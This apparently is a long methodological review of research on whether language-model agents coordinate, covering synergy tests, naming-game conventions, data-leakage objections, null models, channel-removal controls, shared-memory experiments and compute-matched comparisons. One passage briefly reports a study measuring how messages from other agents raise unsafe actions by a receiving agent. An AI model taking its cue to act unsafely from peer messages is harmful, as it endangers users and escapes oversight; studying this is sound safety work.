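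If the real data score higher than jointly shuffled data, the past helps to predict the future. That would be true of almost any agents that respond to feedback, including ones that ignore the others. Scoring higher than separately shifted data would be better evidence that the agents' guesses fit together, though the shared feedback could still be the reason. The results section refers to block shuffles, so Riedl probably used the joint version for the main figures. Some of his analyses used blocks of two rounds, which keep about half of the steps from one round to the next intact and so make the test less sensitive.

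### The null model decides the result

Neither version keeps the rule that links the sum to the next round's guesses. Riedl therefore also simulated agents that only do binary search. Ten such agents always make the same guess, so they find the target only if it is divisible by ten. He subtracted their behaviour from the real data and measured the synergy in what was left.

The choice of baseline reversed the results for emergence capacity when Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins. These are the p-values for synergy above the shuffled level:

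| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trends | 0.0004 | 0.0000032 | 0.991 |
| Simulated binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

After time trends are removed, the plain and persona groups seem to have synergy and the theory-of-mind groups do not. Only the theory-of-mind groups seem to have it when compared with binary search, so an analyst who ran just one of these tests could have published either conclusion, depending on which test they chose.

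Riedl trusts the binary-search result because that null model includes agents that follow the feedback independently. He thinks only the theory-of-mind prompt made agents complement one another in a way that independent feedback-following does not explain. He attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. Other results fit this reading. When he used only the first ten rounds, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones with significant synergy on the practical criterion (p = 0.028). They also had more lasting differences between agents, and they were the only groups in which three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled data did.

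The binary-search baseline is the better choice in principle, since it contains the shared feedback, but the evidence from it is weak. With three bins, two agents have nine possible combinations of present guesses and nine of next guesses, which makes 81 cells. A group that finishes in 15 rounds provides only 14 observations. Any doubt this casts on the 0.991 applies equally to the 0.025, which comes from the same bins. A p-value of 0.025 would also not be significant after Holm's correction for three conditions, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.017.

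The tests are also one-sided, so a p-value of 0.999 means that the plain groups had clearly less synergy than the shuffled data after Riedl subtracted binary search. The same was true of the theory-of-mind groups after he removed time trends. A lack of coordination doesn't easily explain less synergy than chance. Subtracting binary search may itself have added a pattern to the data, for instance if real and simulated groups received different feedback after the first few rounds.

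In the main two-bin analysis of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the theory-of-mind condition has the weakest evidence of the three on both measures, although Riedl's web page about the paper describes both as significantly elevated in that condition. Only 18% of its groups had significant emergence capacity, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, and its bias-corrected result was not significant (p = 0.099). Three agents also predicted no more than the best two of them. Riedl takes this to mean that the groups became stable through alignment between pairs, but it is little evidence of a division of labour across the whole group.

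### How 3.5% became overwhelming evidence

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

This is possible because Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all the groups, including those that are not significant. If every one of the 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻³⁰. The 21 or so significant groups could not have produced Riedl's result alone. If each of them had the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles allow, 1/201, and the other groups' p-values were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the combined p-value would still be around 0.5. So the other groups' p-values must tend to be low, unless the program recorded at least one p-value as zero, which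 would make the sum infinite and the combined p-value zero.

The 3.5% gives little information by itself. Among groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% were individually significant on the same criterion, and the combined p-value was 1.

Slightly low p-values in hundreds of groups could reflect weak synergy that most of the groups share, but they could equally reflect a small mismatch between the data and the null model. If the shuffle destroys the order of the rounds, and every agent that does binary search produces some order, most groups will look slightly unusual compared with the shuffled data, and Fisher's method will combine these small differences into an extremely significant result. A histogram of the 600 p-values would help rule out p-values recorded as zero. Running the same test on the simulated binary searchers would show whether agents that ignore one another also produce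 slightly low p-values.

A fairer null model would also give each simulated agent the randomness and habits of a real one, but no ability to reason about the rest of the group. Riedl's binary searchers are identical and never vary, whereas language models' guesses vary at a temperature of 1, and personas may make some agents habitually guess higher than others. Random variation can break up a cycle of 50 and 60 without any agent planning it. In preliminary runs, Riedl found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

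## Conventions that arise in repeated games: learned in the group or known beforehand

Riedl's agents never saw one another's guesses. In the *naming game*, each agent sees its partner's choice, and whole populations end up using the same word. Researchers disagree about whether language models work out such a convention among themselves or act on what they already know about such games.

The game comes from research on how a shared vocabulary could arise without anyone designing it. In the classic version, simple simulated agents have to agree on a name for one object. Each agent has a list of words, which starts out empty. The simulation repeats these steps:

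1. Pick two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener's list contains that word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

The agents' word lists grow at first, then pairs of agents begin to agree, and finally one word takes over. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so 100 times as many agents need 1,000 times as many interactions. These agents know no language and have no goals, so even a very simple null model predicts consensus in a naming game.

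### The game with language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) replaced the simple agents with language models. In each interaction, two random members of a population of 24 choose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt contains the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. It describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population.

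Groups of agents running three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all reached consensus. Two random choices from ten letters match 10% of the time, but by about round 15 one letter was dominant for every model except Llama 2, the oldest, which took longer. A round is enough pairings for each agent to play once or twice. Llama 3 also reached consensus in a test with 200 agents and in one with all 26 letters to choose from.

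Some letters became the convention in far more than the roughly one-tenth of runs expected if all the letters were equivalent. To test whether agents preferred those letters before any contact, Flint Ashery and colleagues collected thousands of first choices from agents with empty memories, an isolated-copy baseline. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 favoured some letters, while Llama 2 and Claude showed no clear preference.

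The simplest case has two letters, Q and M:

| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 (population 48) | 1 (population 48) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 (population 24) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 (population 24) | 5 (population 24) |
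| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 (population 24) | 11 (population 24) |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. (The supplement gives Llama 2's counts as 5,010 and 4,090, but the p-value fits 5,010 and 4,990, so 4,090 is probably a misprint.) Flint Ashery and colleagues call the lopsided results *collective bias*, a preference that appears in the group but not in agents tested alone.

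The evidence is very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, whose runs split 26 to 14. If both letters were equally likely to win, 8% of sets of 40 runs would split at least that unevenly. When Llama 3 chose between F and J, the split was 24 to 16, which is also unremarkable (p = 0.27).

The last two columns show how stable each convention is. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter. They then added *committed* agents, which always play the other letter, and counted how many it took to convert the rest. Among 48 Llama 3 agents, a single committed agent could overturn Q, whereas overturning M took six. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents.

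### How a group can prefer a letter that its members do not

An agent with no preference at the start may still treat the two letters differently once it has a history. With one interaction in memory, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

This rule alone can't produce consensus. If one agent says Q and its partner says M, both switch, and the population has as many agents on each letter as before. The outcome depends on how agents act when they have longer memories. Agents that had matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 93.6% of the time. Agents that had matched on M and then met a Q switched to Q only 84.1% of the time and stayed with M the other 15.9%. When one agent of each kind meets the other, the expected number choosing M next is 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095, up from one, and these small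 gains add up over many meetings.

An isolated copy would show the same asymmetry if the analyst gave it an invented history, so a baseline that tests only empty memories is too narrow. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of choosing each word for all 1,365 possible memories, given two words and up to five remembered interactions. Simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities behaved much like populations of real language models. Collective bias is thus partly a shared prior about how to respond to a history, and the interactions compound it.

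### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the consensus may be less interesting than it looks. They point to a line in the code that cuts an agent's list of words down to the last one that matched, as in the classic game. They argue that if the program favours words that have already matched, it is trivial that agents keep choosing them.

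Their main objection concerns *data leakage*, which happens when researchers test a model on something it saw in training. Coordination games have a large literature, so an agent might recognise the game, know that repeating a successful choice is best and that such games end in agreement, and act on that knowledge. It would behave just like an agent that had learned only from its partners, so observing its behaviour could not show which kind of agent it was.

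To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules, without any history of play, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any known model or theory in social science, what the best move after a success was, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the scores by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the game would settle on one choice.

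This shows that many models can describe the game when asked, but not that they use this knowledge when they play. They may not need it, because the prompt already states that matching earns points. The question about convergence also presupposes that the game converges. The test lacks a base rate as well. If the same models predicted agreement in a game that rewards players for choosing differently, their correct answers about this one would be weak evidence that they know the game.

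### Which points answer which objection

Flint Ashery and colleagues responded a month later in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They say that the rule in that line of code is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't make agreement across the whole population trivial, because different pairs can settle on different words. This is not very convincing, since the classic game reaches consensus with exactly that rule and no language model. Their stronger point is that the rule treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why M beat Q in all 40 runs.

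They may also have conceded too much. The original paper describes a rolling memory of five interactions and does not mention deleting anything after a match. Llama 3.1 agents occasionally abandoned a letter that had just matched, which would have been impossible if the program had removed the alternative. The paper also simulates the classic game for comparison, so the disputed line may belong to that simulation, though neither side says so. The follow-up study's model has no deletion rule, and its populations still nearly always converge. The objection would apply better to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, where the model only classifies a word as known or unknown and the program then deletes the other words.

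On data leakage, the reply makes several points of unequal strength:

- **The letters are equivalent.** Knowing that such games end in agreement doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose. This answers the suggestion that agents recite a known winner, but they could still know that there will be one.
- **Models think they have one opponent.** Flint Ashery and colleagues asked each model they tested, five times, whether it was playing against a single player or a population. Every answer was a single player. They add that if agents locked in their first successful letter, as the models recommend, different pairs would lock in different letters and the population would stay divided. This is the best argument against the idea that agents know how the population will end up and bring it about. It doesn't exclude a weaker form of leakage, in which training taught models how to adapt to a partner.
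- **Committed minorities can overturn a convention.** An agent following a fixed script would ignore them. But an agent that understood coordination games would switch letters if most of its recent partners had, so this rules out only a crude kind of leakage.
- **Llama 3.1 leaves a working convention by itself.** Textbook players would keep it, so this is good evidence that the model is not just following the textbook. It also reveals a different shared prior, in favour of M.
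- **Models play other games oddly.** In the prisoner's dilemma, they act neither like typical people nor like players who know the trick. That is indirect evidence at best, because a model could use its knowledge in one game and not in another.

The reply also argues that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses its knowledge of the game, but concedes that this is hard to test conclusively.

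### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

A related study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, first appeared as a preprint (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). ScienceAlert covered it in August 2026 under the headline *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). The study's agents have no memory and earn no points. Half start with option k and half with option z. At each step, one random agent sees a list of all the others, described in the prompt as its friends, with the option each supports. It then chooses which option to support. The researchers randomly swap the names k and z between steps so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

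De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by

m = (supporters of k − supporters of z) / N,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports k. For nearly all of the ten models they tested, the probability that an agent chooses k was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly the majority influences an agent's choice. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. An agent that copied a random member of the group would choose k 60% of the time. The formula also gives 60% when β = 1, but it gives 69% when β = 2, so the agent then chooses k more often than it would by copying at random.

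If β is below 1, the group stays near an even split. Above 1, a majority favors one option, but unanimity requires β above about ½ ln N. At that value, an agent facing a unanimous group still dissents with probability of about 1/N, so there is typically about one dissenter at a time, and soon there is at some moment none. Below that value, there are usually several dissenters, and the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with N.

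For most models, the majority force β falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimate the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. These limits come more from fitted curves than from many large runs. For example, the preprint's time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from one simulation.

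Counting ability does not explain the differences between models. When the researchers asked which letter was more common in nearly balanced lists of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet of the two, only GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority in the group experiment.

The study is clear evidence that the agents influenced each other, because each agent's choice depended on the choices it saw, but weaker evidence that they coordinated, since they had no shared task and nothing to gain by agreeing. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

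### Random copying as a null model

Agents can also reach consensus through an even simpler process, in which at each step one random agent adopts another random agent's word, whatever it is. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) uses this kind of copying as a baseline for naming games, much as geneticists use random drift as a baseline for natural selection.

Under random copying, each word wins with a probability equal to its starting share. To see why, suppose that x of N agents use M and the rest use Q. The number using M rises by one when a Q agent copies an M agent, and falls by one when an M agent copies a Q agent. Both events have the same probability,

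x(N − x) / N(N − 1),

so the expected share of M never changes. At the end, the share is 1 if M has won and 0 if it has lost. Its average over many runs is therefore the probability that M wins, and this must equal the starting share. If 6 of 24 agents start with M, it wins a quarter of the time.

Every run ends with all agents choosing the same option, although no agent has a reason to prefer it. Tanaka found that real language models also converge without any reward for matching. In populations of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of interactions needed to converge grew roughly with the square of the population size, as a slightly more complex copying model predicts.

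### Comparing the winners of 100 runs

Suppose that an analyst runs 100 separate populations of 24 agents, which choose between M and Q. All 100 end up unanimous. Isolated copies show what the starting share would be on average, and three possible results call for different explanations:

| Isolated copies that choose M | Wins for M expected from random copying | Wins for M observed | Likely explanation |
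|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 52 | Interaction chose the winner |
| 95% | 95 | 97 | A shared prior chose the winner |
| 55% | 55 | 97 | Interaction amplified a small shared prior |

When the runs split 52 to 48 between the two letters, a shared preference for one letter cannot explain the unanimity within each run. If 24 isolated copies each chose at random, they would all agree in only about one group in eight million. The analyst still has to exclude input that is the same for every agent in a run but differs between runs. If every agent in one run saw the list "M, Q" and every agent in the next saw "Q, M", they could all have picked the first letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the list for each agent at every interaction.

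If one letter nearly always wins, a shared prior is the first explanation to suspect. In the second row, a shared prior is enough to explain which letter won, but not why all the agents chose it, since 24 isolated copies would all choose M only 29% of the time. In the third row, 97 wins are more than eight standard deviations above the 55 that random copying predicts. Compared with random copying, interaction also had a large effect on Llama 3, whose agents initially chose M slightly less than half of the time but settled on it in all 40 runs.

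Amplification can start from a preference too small to detect. Random copying assumes that agents favour a word only at the start, but a real model may favour it slightly every time it speaks. Tanaka's approximation for an evenly divided population is

P(M wins) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α)),

where h is the amount that the preference adds to the log-odds of saying M, and α is how far a listener moves towards each word it hears. If h is 0.01 and α is 0.2, M wins 60% of the time among 8 agents, 77% among 24 and more than 99.99% among 200. An isolated copy with this preference would choose M 50.25% of the time. Even 10,000 first choices have a standard error of half a percentage point, so they would usually not reveal it.

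The analyst should compare winners at several population sizes. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. Flint and colleagues found that, for every model and word pair, the winner became more predictable as the population grew, until it was certain. According to NERDS (2026), a research group that took part in the study, the size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Interaction sometimes reversed a preference. Llama agents tested alone favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

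The definition of a norm in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) requires that similar communities be able to settle on different behaviour. Anagnou and Salge count the original naming game as a norm, but only a weak case, because some letters win in so many runs. The game no longer qualifies above the group size at which the winner becomes certain.

Another check is to set the starting shares directly. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a preference h to the earlier formula, which becomes ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}. They ran groups of 50 agents on Google's Gemma 3 27B with different starting shares. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewable energy, so the shared prior decided the outcome whatever the starting shares. Groups choosing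 between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification from an even start, but nearly always settled on biological sex classification if 45 of the 50 agents began with it, so a large enough majority could override the shared prior.

### Why different winners do not settle the dispute

A split of 52 to 48 shows that the agents did not all know that M would win, but they could still have known that one of the letters would. Even an agent that had read every paper on the naming game would have to make its first choice arbitrarily and then see which letter its partners used. A hundred populations of such agents would split about evenly, and so would a hundred populations of random copiers that knew nothing about the game.

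Disguising the game does little to rule out prior knowledge. Flint Ashery and colleagues also used random six-character strings as names, which removed the familiar letters but kept the familiar payoffs. Tanaka removed the payoffs, but a model might still recognise a task in which partners name the same object.

Prior knowledge is a serious problem for the claim that language models invent conventions as a society without any might have done. For the claim that agents influence one another, it makes little difference where they learned to respond to a partner. People bring such knowledge to games too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite research suggesting that economics students reach the textbook outcome more often than others.

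Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an entirely new game, though they doubt that anything short of strict control over the training data would fully solve the problem. Another test could use a game that only looks familiar. The prompt might describe a partnership game in the usual words but leave out the payoff rule, while the program rewards whichever letter fewer agents are using. Agents that relied on what they knew about such games would converge and lose points, whereas agents that learned from their results would stay divided.

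## Removing the channel between agents in an experiment

A researcher who runs the agents can test whether they influence one another by removing the channel between them in randomly chosen groups. Shuffled records often can't settle this, because agents that read one another's posts may also share an operator or a template that nobody recorded. Random assignment makes groups with such hidden similarities equally likely to keep the channel or lose it. If the two sets of groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the channel caused the difference, even if the researcher never learns what the agents had in common.

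The result still depends on what exactly the researcher removed, and there are several controls to choose from:

| Control | What an agent gets | What the comparison with a real channel shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | No forum or store at all | The effect of the tool and its contents together | The prompt and tools also change |
| Private channel | The same interface, but only its own entries | The effect of other agents' entries | Agents may act differently when nobody ever answers |
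| Replaced messages | Messages from another group or task | The effect of messages that fit the situation | A wrong message can mislead |
| Channel filled in advance | Entries that the researcher wrote | Whether agents use information once it is there | It doesn't show whether agents would have written it |

An experiment that removes the channel between agents needs something to replace the message. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of how models revise their estimates, first gives an agent an estimate and presents it as the agent's own. The prompt then either shows another participant's estimate or just asks the agent to reconsider. Without the second version, revisions that the agent would have made anyway would count as peer influence.

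This control also fails if another channel stays open, such as a shared folder that agents can still use after losing direct messages. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) covers 1,902 runs with teams of coding agents, in which shared files could replace repeated direct messages. In teams of eight, shared files cut output by about 42% on tasks that needed many messages.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages affect agents' safety, compares three conditions that continue from the same saved history. The receiving agent gets the real message, no message, or a neutral text in the same format. If the agent acted unsafely in 30% of cases with the real message, 26% with the neutral text and 20% with no message, the real message would add 10 percentage points over no message, but only four of them would depend on its content.

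Even neutral text can affect how agents behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents switched actions between rounds of a game. For a Qwen model, filler text reduced switching by 7.4 points, but the same text increased it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed it to the partner. The partner's real message reduced switching by 21.1 points compared with the attributed filler, and therefore by only about 13 points compared with no message.

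Messages from another task look natural but can harm performance. In *LatBridge* (2026), where models pass one another internal states instead of text, Qwen models solved 22.7% of a set of mathematics problems with the right states and 0.4% with states from other problems. A mismatched message can give a different result from no message, so that drop doesn't measure how much communication helped. A substitute can also be too easy to ignore. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that, in every set of questions, a message from another question changed fewer of the receiver's answers than the real message did.

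### Signalling and listening

Checking whether agents' messages match their actions cannot replace these controls, as *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed. The paper distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes what another agent does.

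They trained pairs of small neural networks (not language models) to play games whose payoffs changed every round. Before acting, each agent could send the other a symbol. To measure signalling, they calculated the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

This measure is zero if the message gives no information about the action. It averaged 0.20 in the smallest games, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves.

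Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The measure was still 0.20, although no agent's message could have affected the other agent. The same network layers produced an agent's action and its message, which made the two related by accident. With separate networks, the measure fell to 0.03. To test whether agents in the original pairs listened, the researchers changed only the message. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, this had almost no effect on the other agent's choice.

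Correlating one agent's messages with another's actions can also fail to detect that the second agent is using the messages. Suppose the payoffs change each round, A always announces its move truthfully, and B chooses the best response to that move. Over many rounds, B's moves may show no correlation with A's announcements, even though B uses every one.

Lowe and colleagues also warn against removing the channel only after training, since neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel. For language agents, the equivalent is to set the condition at the start of each run, because agents that lose a forum halfway through may spend the rest of the run dealing with error messages.

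### Agents with a store that nobody called shared

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues at Tampere University used most of these controls in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026). They tested whether agents would use one another's work without being told that other agents existed, as had happened in the July 2026 incident.

Each run has four agents on the same model. Two get ordinary arithmetic problems, and the other two each get half of a joint problem. In one run, agent A was given 659838, agent B was given 861298, and both had to submit the product of the two numbers' digit sums. A could work out that its digit sum was 39 and B that its was 34, but neither had the other's number, so each needed the other's result to reach 1,326.

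An agent has up to 20 steps, and at each one it can list the entries in a store, read one, write one, or submit its answer. The prompt describes the store as a way to avoid repeating work in long assignments but omits that all four agents share it. In this run, A and B found the store empty, and each saved its half under the name in the task. They then looked again, read each other's halves and submitted 1,326.

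Abrahamsson and colleagues count any case of an agent reading another agent's entry as coordination. *Cross-agent reading* is a more accurate name, since the reader may ignore the entry. *Joint success*, in which both members of the pair submit the right answer, is better evidence that they managed a shared task. It is unlikely to happen by chance, because the most common digit sum of a six-digit number occurs only about 6% of the time, so two agents that guessed each other's halves would both be right in about 0.3% of runs.

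The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second researcher rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original program or its results. Cross-agent reading occurred in all 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both versions, but in none of the 100 runs with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in the original lab. Joint success never occurred in 1,214 runs without cross-agent reading.

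Removing the store altogether also changed the prompt and the available actions. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which some agents had private stores with the same prompt and operations. They also removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from some prompts. These are GPT-6 Astra's results, out of 50 runs in each version:

| Store | Told to check again | A pair member wrote to the store | Cross-agent reading | Joint success |
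|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The zeros for private stores are unsurprising, because the agents could only guess. But the zeros confirm that the answer did not leak some other way, and that having a store to write in was not enough by itself.

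The instruction to check again mattered because of timing. Every agent looked at the store in its first step, when it was still empty, and its partner typically wrote a step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after their partner had written, while no agent did so without it. These agents therefore coordinated only when they shared a store and their prompts included this ordinary instruction, which was the same for every agent.

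Filling the store in advance helped explain why some models rarely succeeded. They could use a partner's half but seldom wrote their own. In the shared store, Claude Sonnet 5 had joint success in 0 and 1 of 50 runs. When the researchers put the partner's half in the store beforehand, it succeeded in 48 and 50. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never written its half in the original lab's 100 runs, succeeded every time when the partner's half was already there.

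The experiment is less informative about intent. Agents wrote to private stores about as often as to shared ones, but they had no way to tell the two apart. The similar rates are therefore consistent both with agents keeping notes for themselves and with agents hoping somebody would read their entries. In the original lab's main study, only 21 of the 381 pair members that read another agent's entry mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and none of those 21 ran on GPT-6 Astra.

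The tasks also made coordination easier than it might be elsewhere. They gave both agents the names C_A and C_B, so each knew what to call its own half and what to look for.

### Seventeen runs that became two

The second researcher wrote their own prompts and tested the models with them before using the original prompts. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs. But it had no joint successes, and its agents never listed the store's contents, so none of them saw another agent's entry in a list.

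The logs contained 76 cross-agent reads. In 57 of them, the entry had a generic name that the model had made up, such as "calc" or "temp". Suppose agent 1 saves 52 as "calc", and agent 2 then saves 77 under the same name, overwriting the 52. When agent 1 reads "calc", it gets 77, and the program records a cross-agent read even though agent 1 was only looking for its own note. In 61 of the 76 reads, the reading agent had earlier written an entry with the same name.

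Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore used a stricter count that included only entries the reader had not written under that name. This reduced the count from 17 runs to two. The stricter count made no difference in the original lab, where most reads used names from the tasks.

As with the shared branch name, agents can choose the same name independently, but here identical names cause them to overwrite one another's data. If each of four agents independently picks "calc" 30% of the time, at least two will pick it in 35% of runs. Agents with private stores can't read one another's entries, so their runs can't directly provide a base rate for cross-agent reading. But an analyst could merge the logs of four such agents in time order and count how often a read would have returned another agent's value. The merged log would still include accidental collisions, but not reads that happened because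 an agent saw another's entry.

### Lost runs and locked designs

Technical details unrelated to coordination changed some of the results. In the test with the second researcher's own prompts, the program accepted only replies written entirely in a fixed format, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence first. Two invalid replies in a row ended an agent's participation, and the researchers had to exclude all 50 of the model's runs. With the original prompts and a parser that skipped the extra text, the second researcher lost no runs, and all 50 had cross-agent reading.

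How requests reached a model also affected the results. With the shared store and the instruction to check again, GPT-5.4 mini showed cross-agent reading in 33 of 50 runs in the original lab but in only 6 of 29 usable runs in the other. The second researcher used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Through OpenRouter, the model sometimes put several actions into one reply, which both programs rejected. When the researchers sent the same 50 requests by different routes, no reply contained several actions if the request went directly to OpenAI, but seven or eight did through OpenRouter.

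These exclusions were not random, because about half of the rejected replies in this part of the experiment began with an attempt to write to the store. The program was therefore removing agents that were about to leave something for a partner. The second count would have been 6 of 50 if none of the 21 lost runs had included cross-agent reading, and 27 of 50 if all of them had, so the lost runs could explain most of the difference between the labs. Researchers should report such bounds whenever a condition can affect which runs are lost.

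Each side sent the other hashes of its designs and results so that later changes would be detectable. Before exchanging results, they also agreed on how to treat incomplete data, so nobody could choose a rule afterwards to make the two versions agree. For example, GPT-5.4 had only one usable run out of 50 in the second version, so they reported its rate as impossible to estimate.

The locking was imperfect in the main study because the original lab ran most of its tests after its author had seen some early results from the other side. Both sides locked the private-store experiment before running it, so its comparisons don't have this weakness. Locking also can't make a measure valid. The first count of cross-agent reads included accidental collisions, and the researchers corrected the second version's figures only after the exchange.

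### Matching compute and scope

Claims that agents perform better together need controls too. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories.

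Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories. If the group found about 133 flaws there and we count all of its tokens, it used about 203,000 per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the separate agents. Even if flaws turned up independently of one another, that difference would have a p-value of about 7%.

This doesn't show that the forum was useless, because no separate agents had the group's budget and freedom. A fair test would give 45 separate agents the same 27 million tokens and the same choice of where to look. Each could have a private forum, and the same judge would assess all the findings and count each distinct flaw once.

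When budgets can't be exactly equal, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends a rule that depends on the claim being tested. To show that communication helped, the separate agents must have used at least as much of the matched resource as the group. To rule out a gain, it is enough that the separate agents did at least as well as the group while using no more of that resource. Anthropic's comparison meets neither condition.

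It is easy to underestimate what a debate costs, because agents have to read one another's answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and after the first round each reads the other K − 1 answers from the round before. If the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in a single separate attempt, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, that is 15 + 8 = 23. A vote among five separate agents would have had less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

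A vote that takes little compute can still be enough to rule out a gain from communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 comparisons from a study by Choi and colleagues. On average, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read anything from one another, was right 74.7% of the time. Taking a vote on five independent answers therefore accounts for the debate's whole 4.5-point gain over a single agent, and debating after that first round lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

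Nine published studies compared groups of agents with both a single attempt and several separate attempts. Groups beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over the several separate attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this share may not be typical of the field. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, with equal thinking budgets, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

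Equal compute still doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw some clues that pointed to a wrong answer and a few of the clues that pointed to the right one. They had to choose among four answers:

| Set-up | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% |
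| Real debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among 30 separate answers, at nearly the same cost as the real debate | 1.0% |

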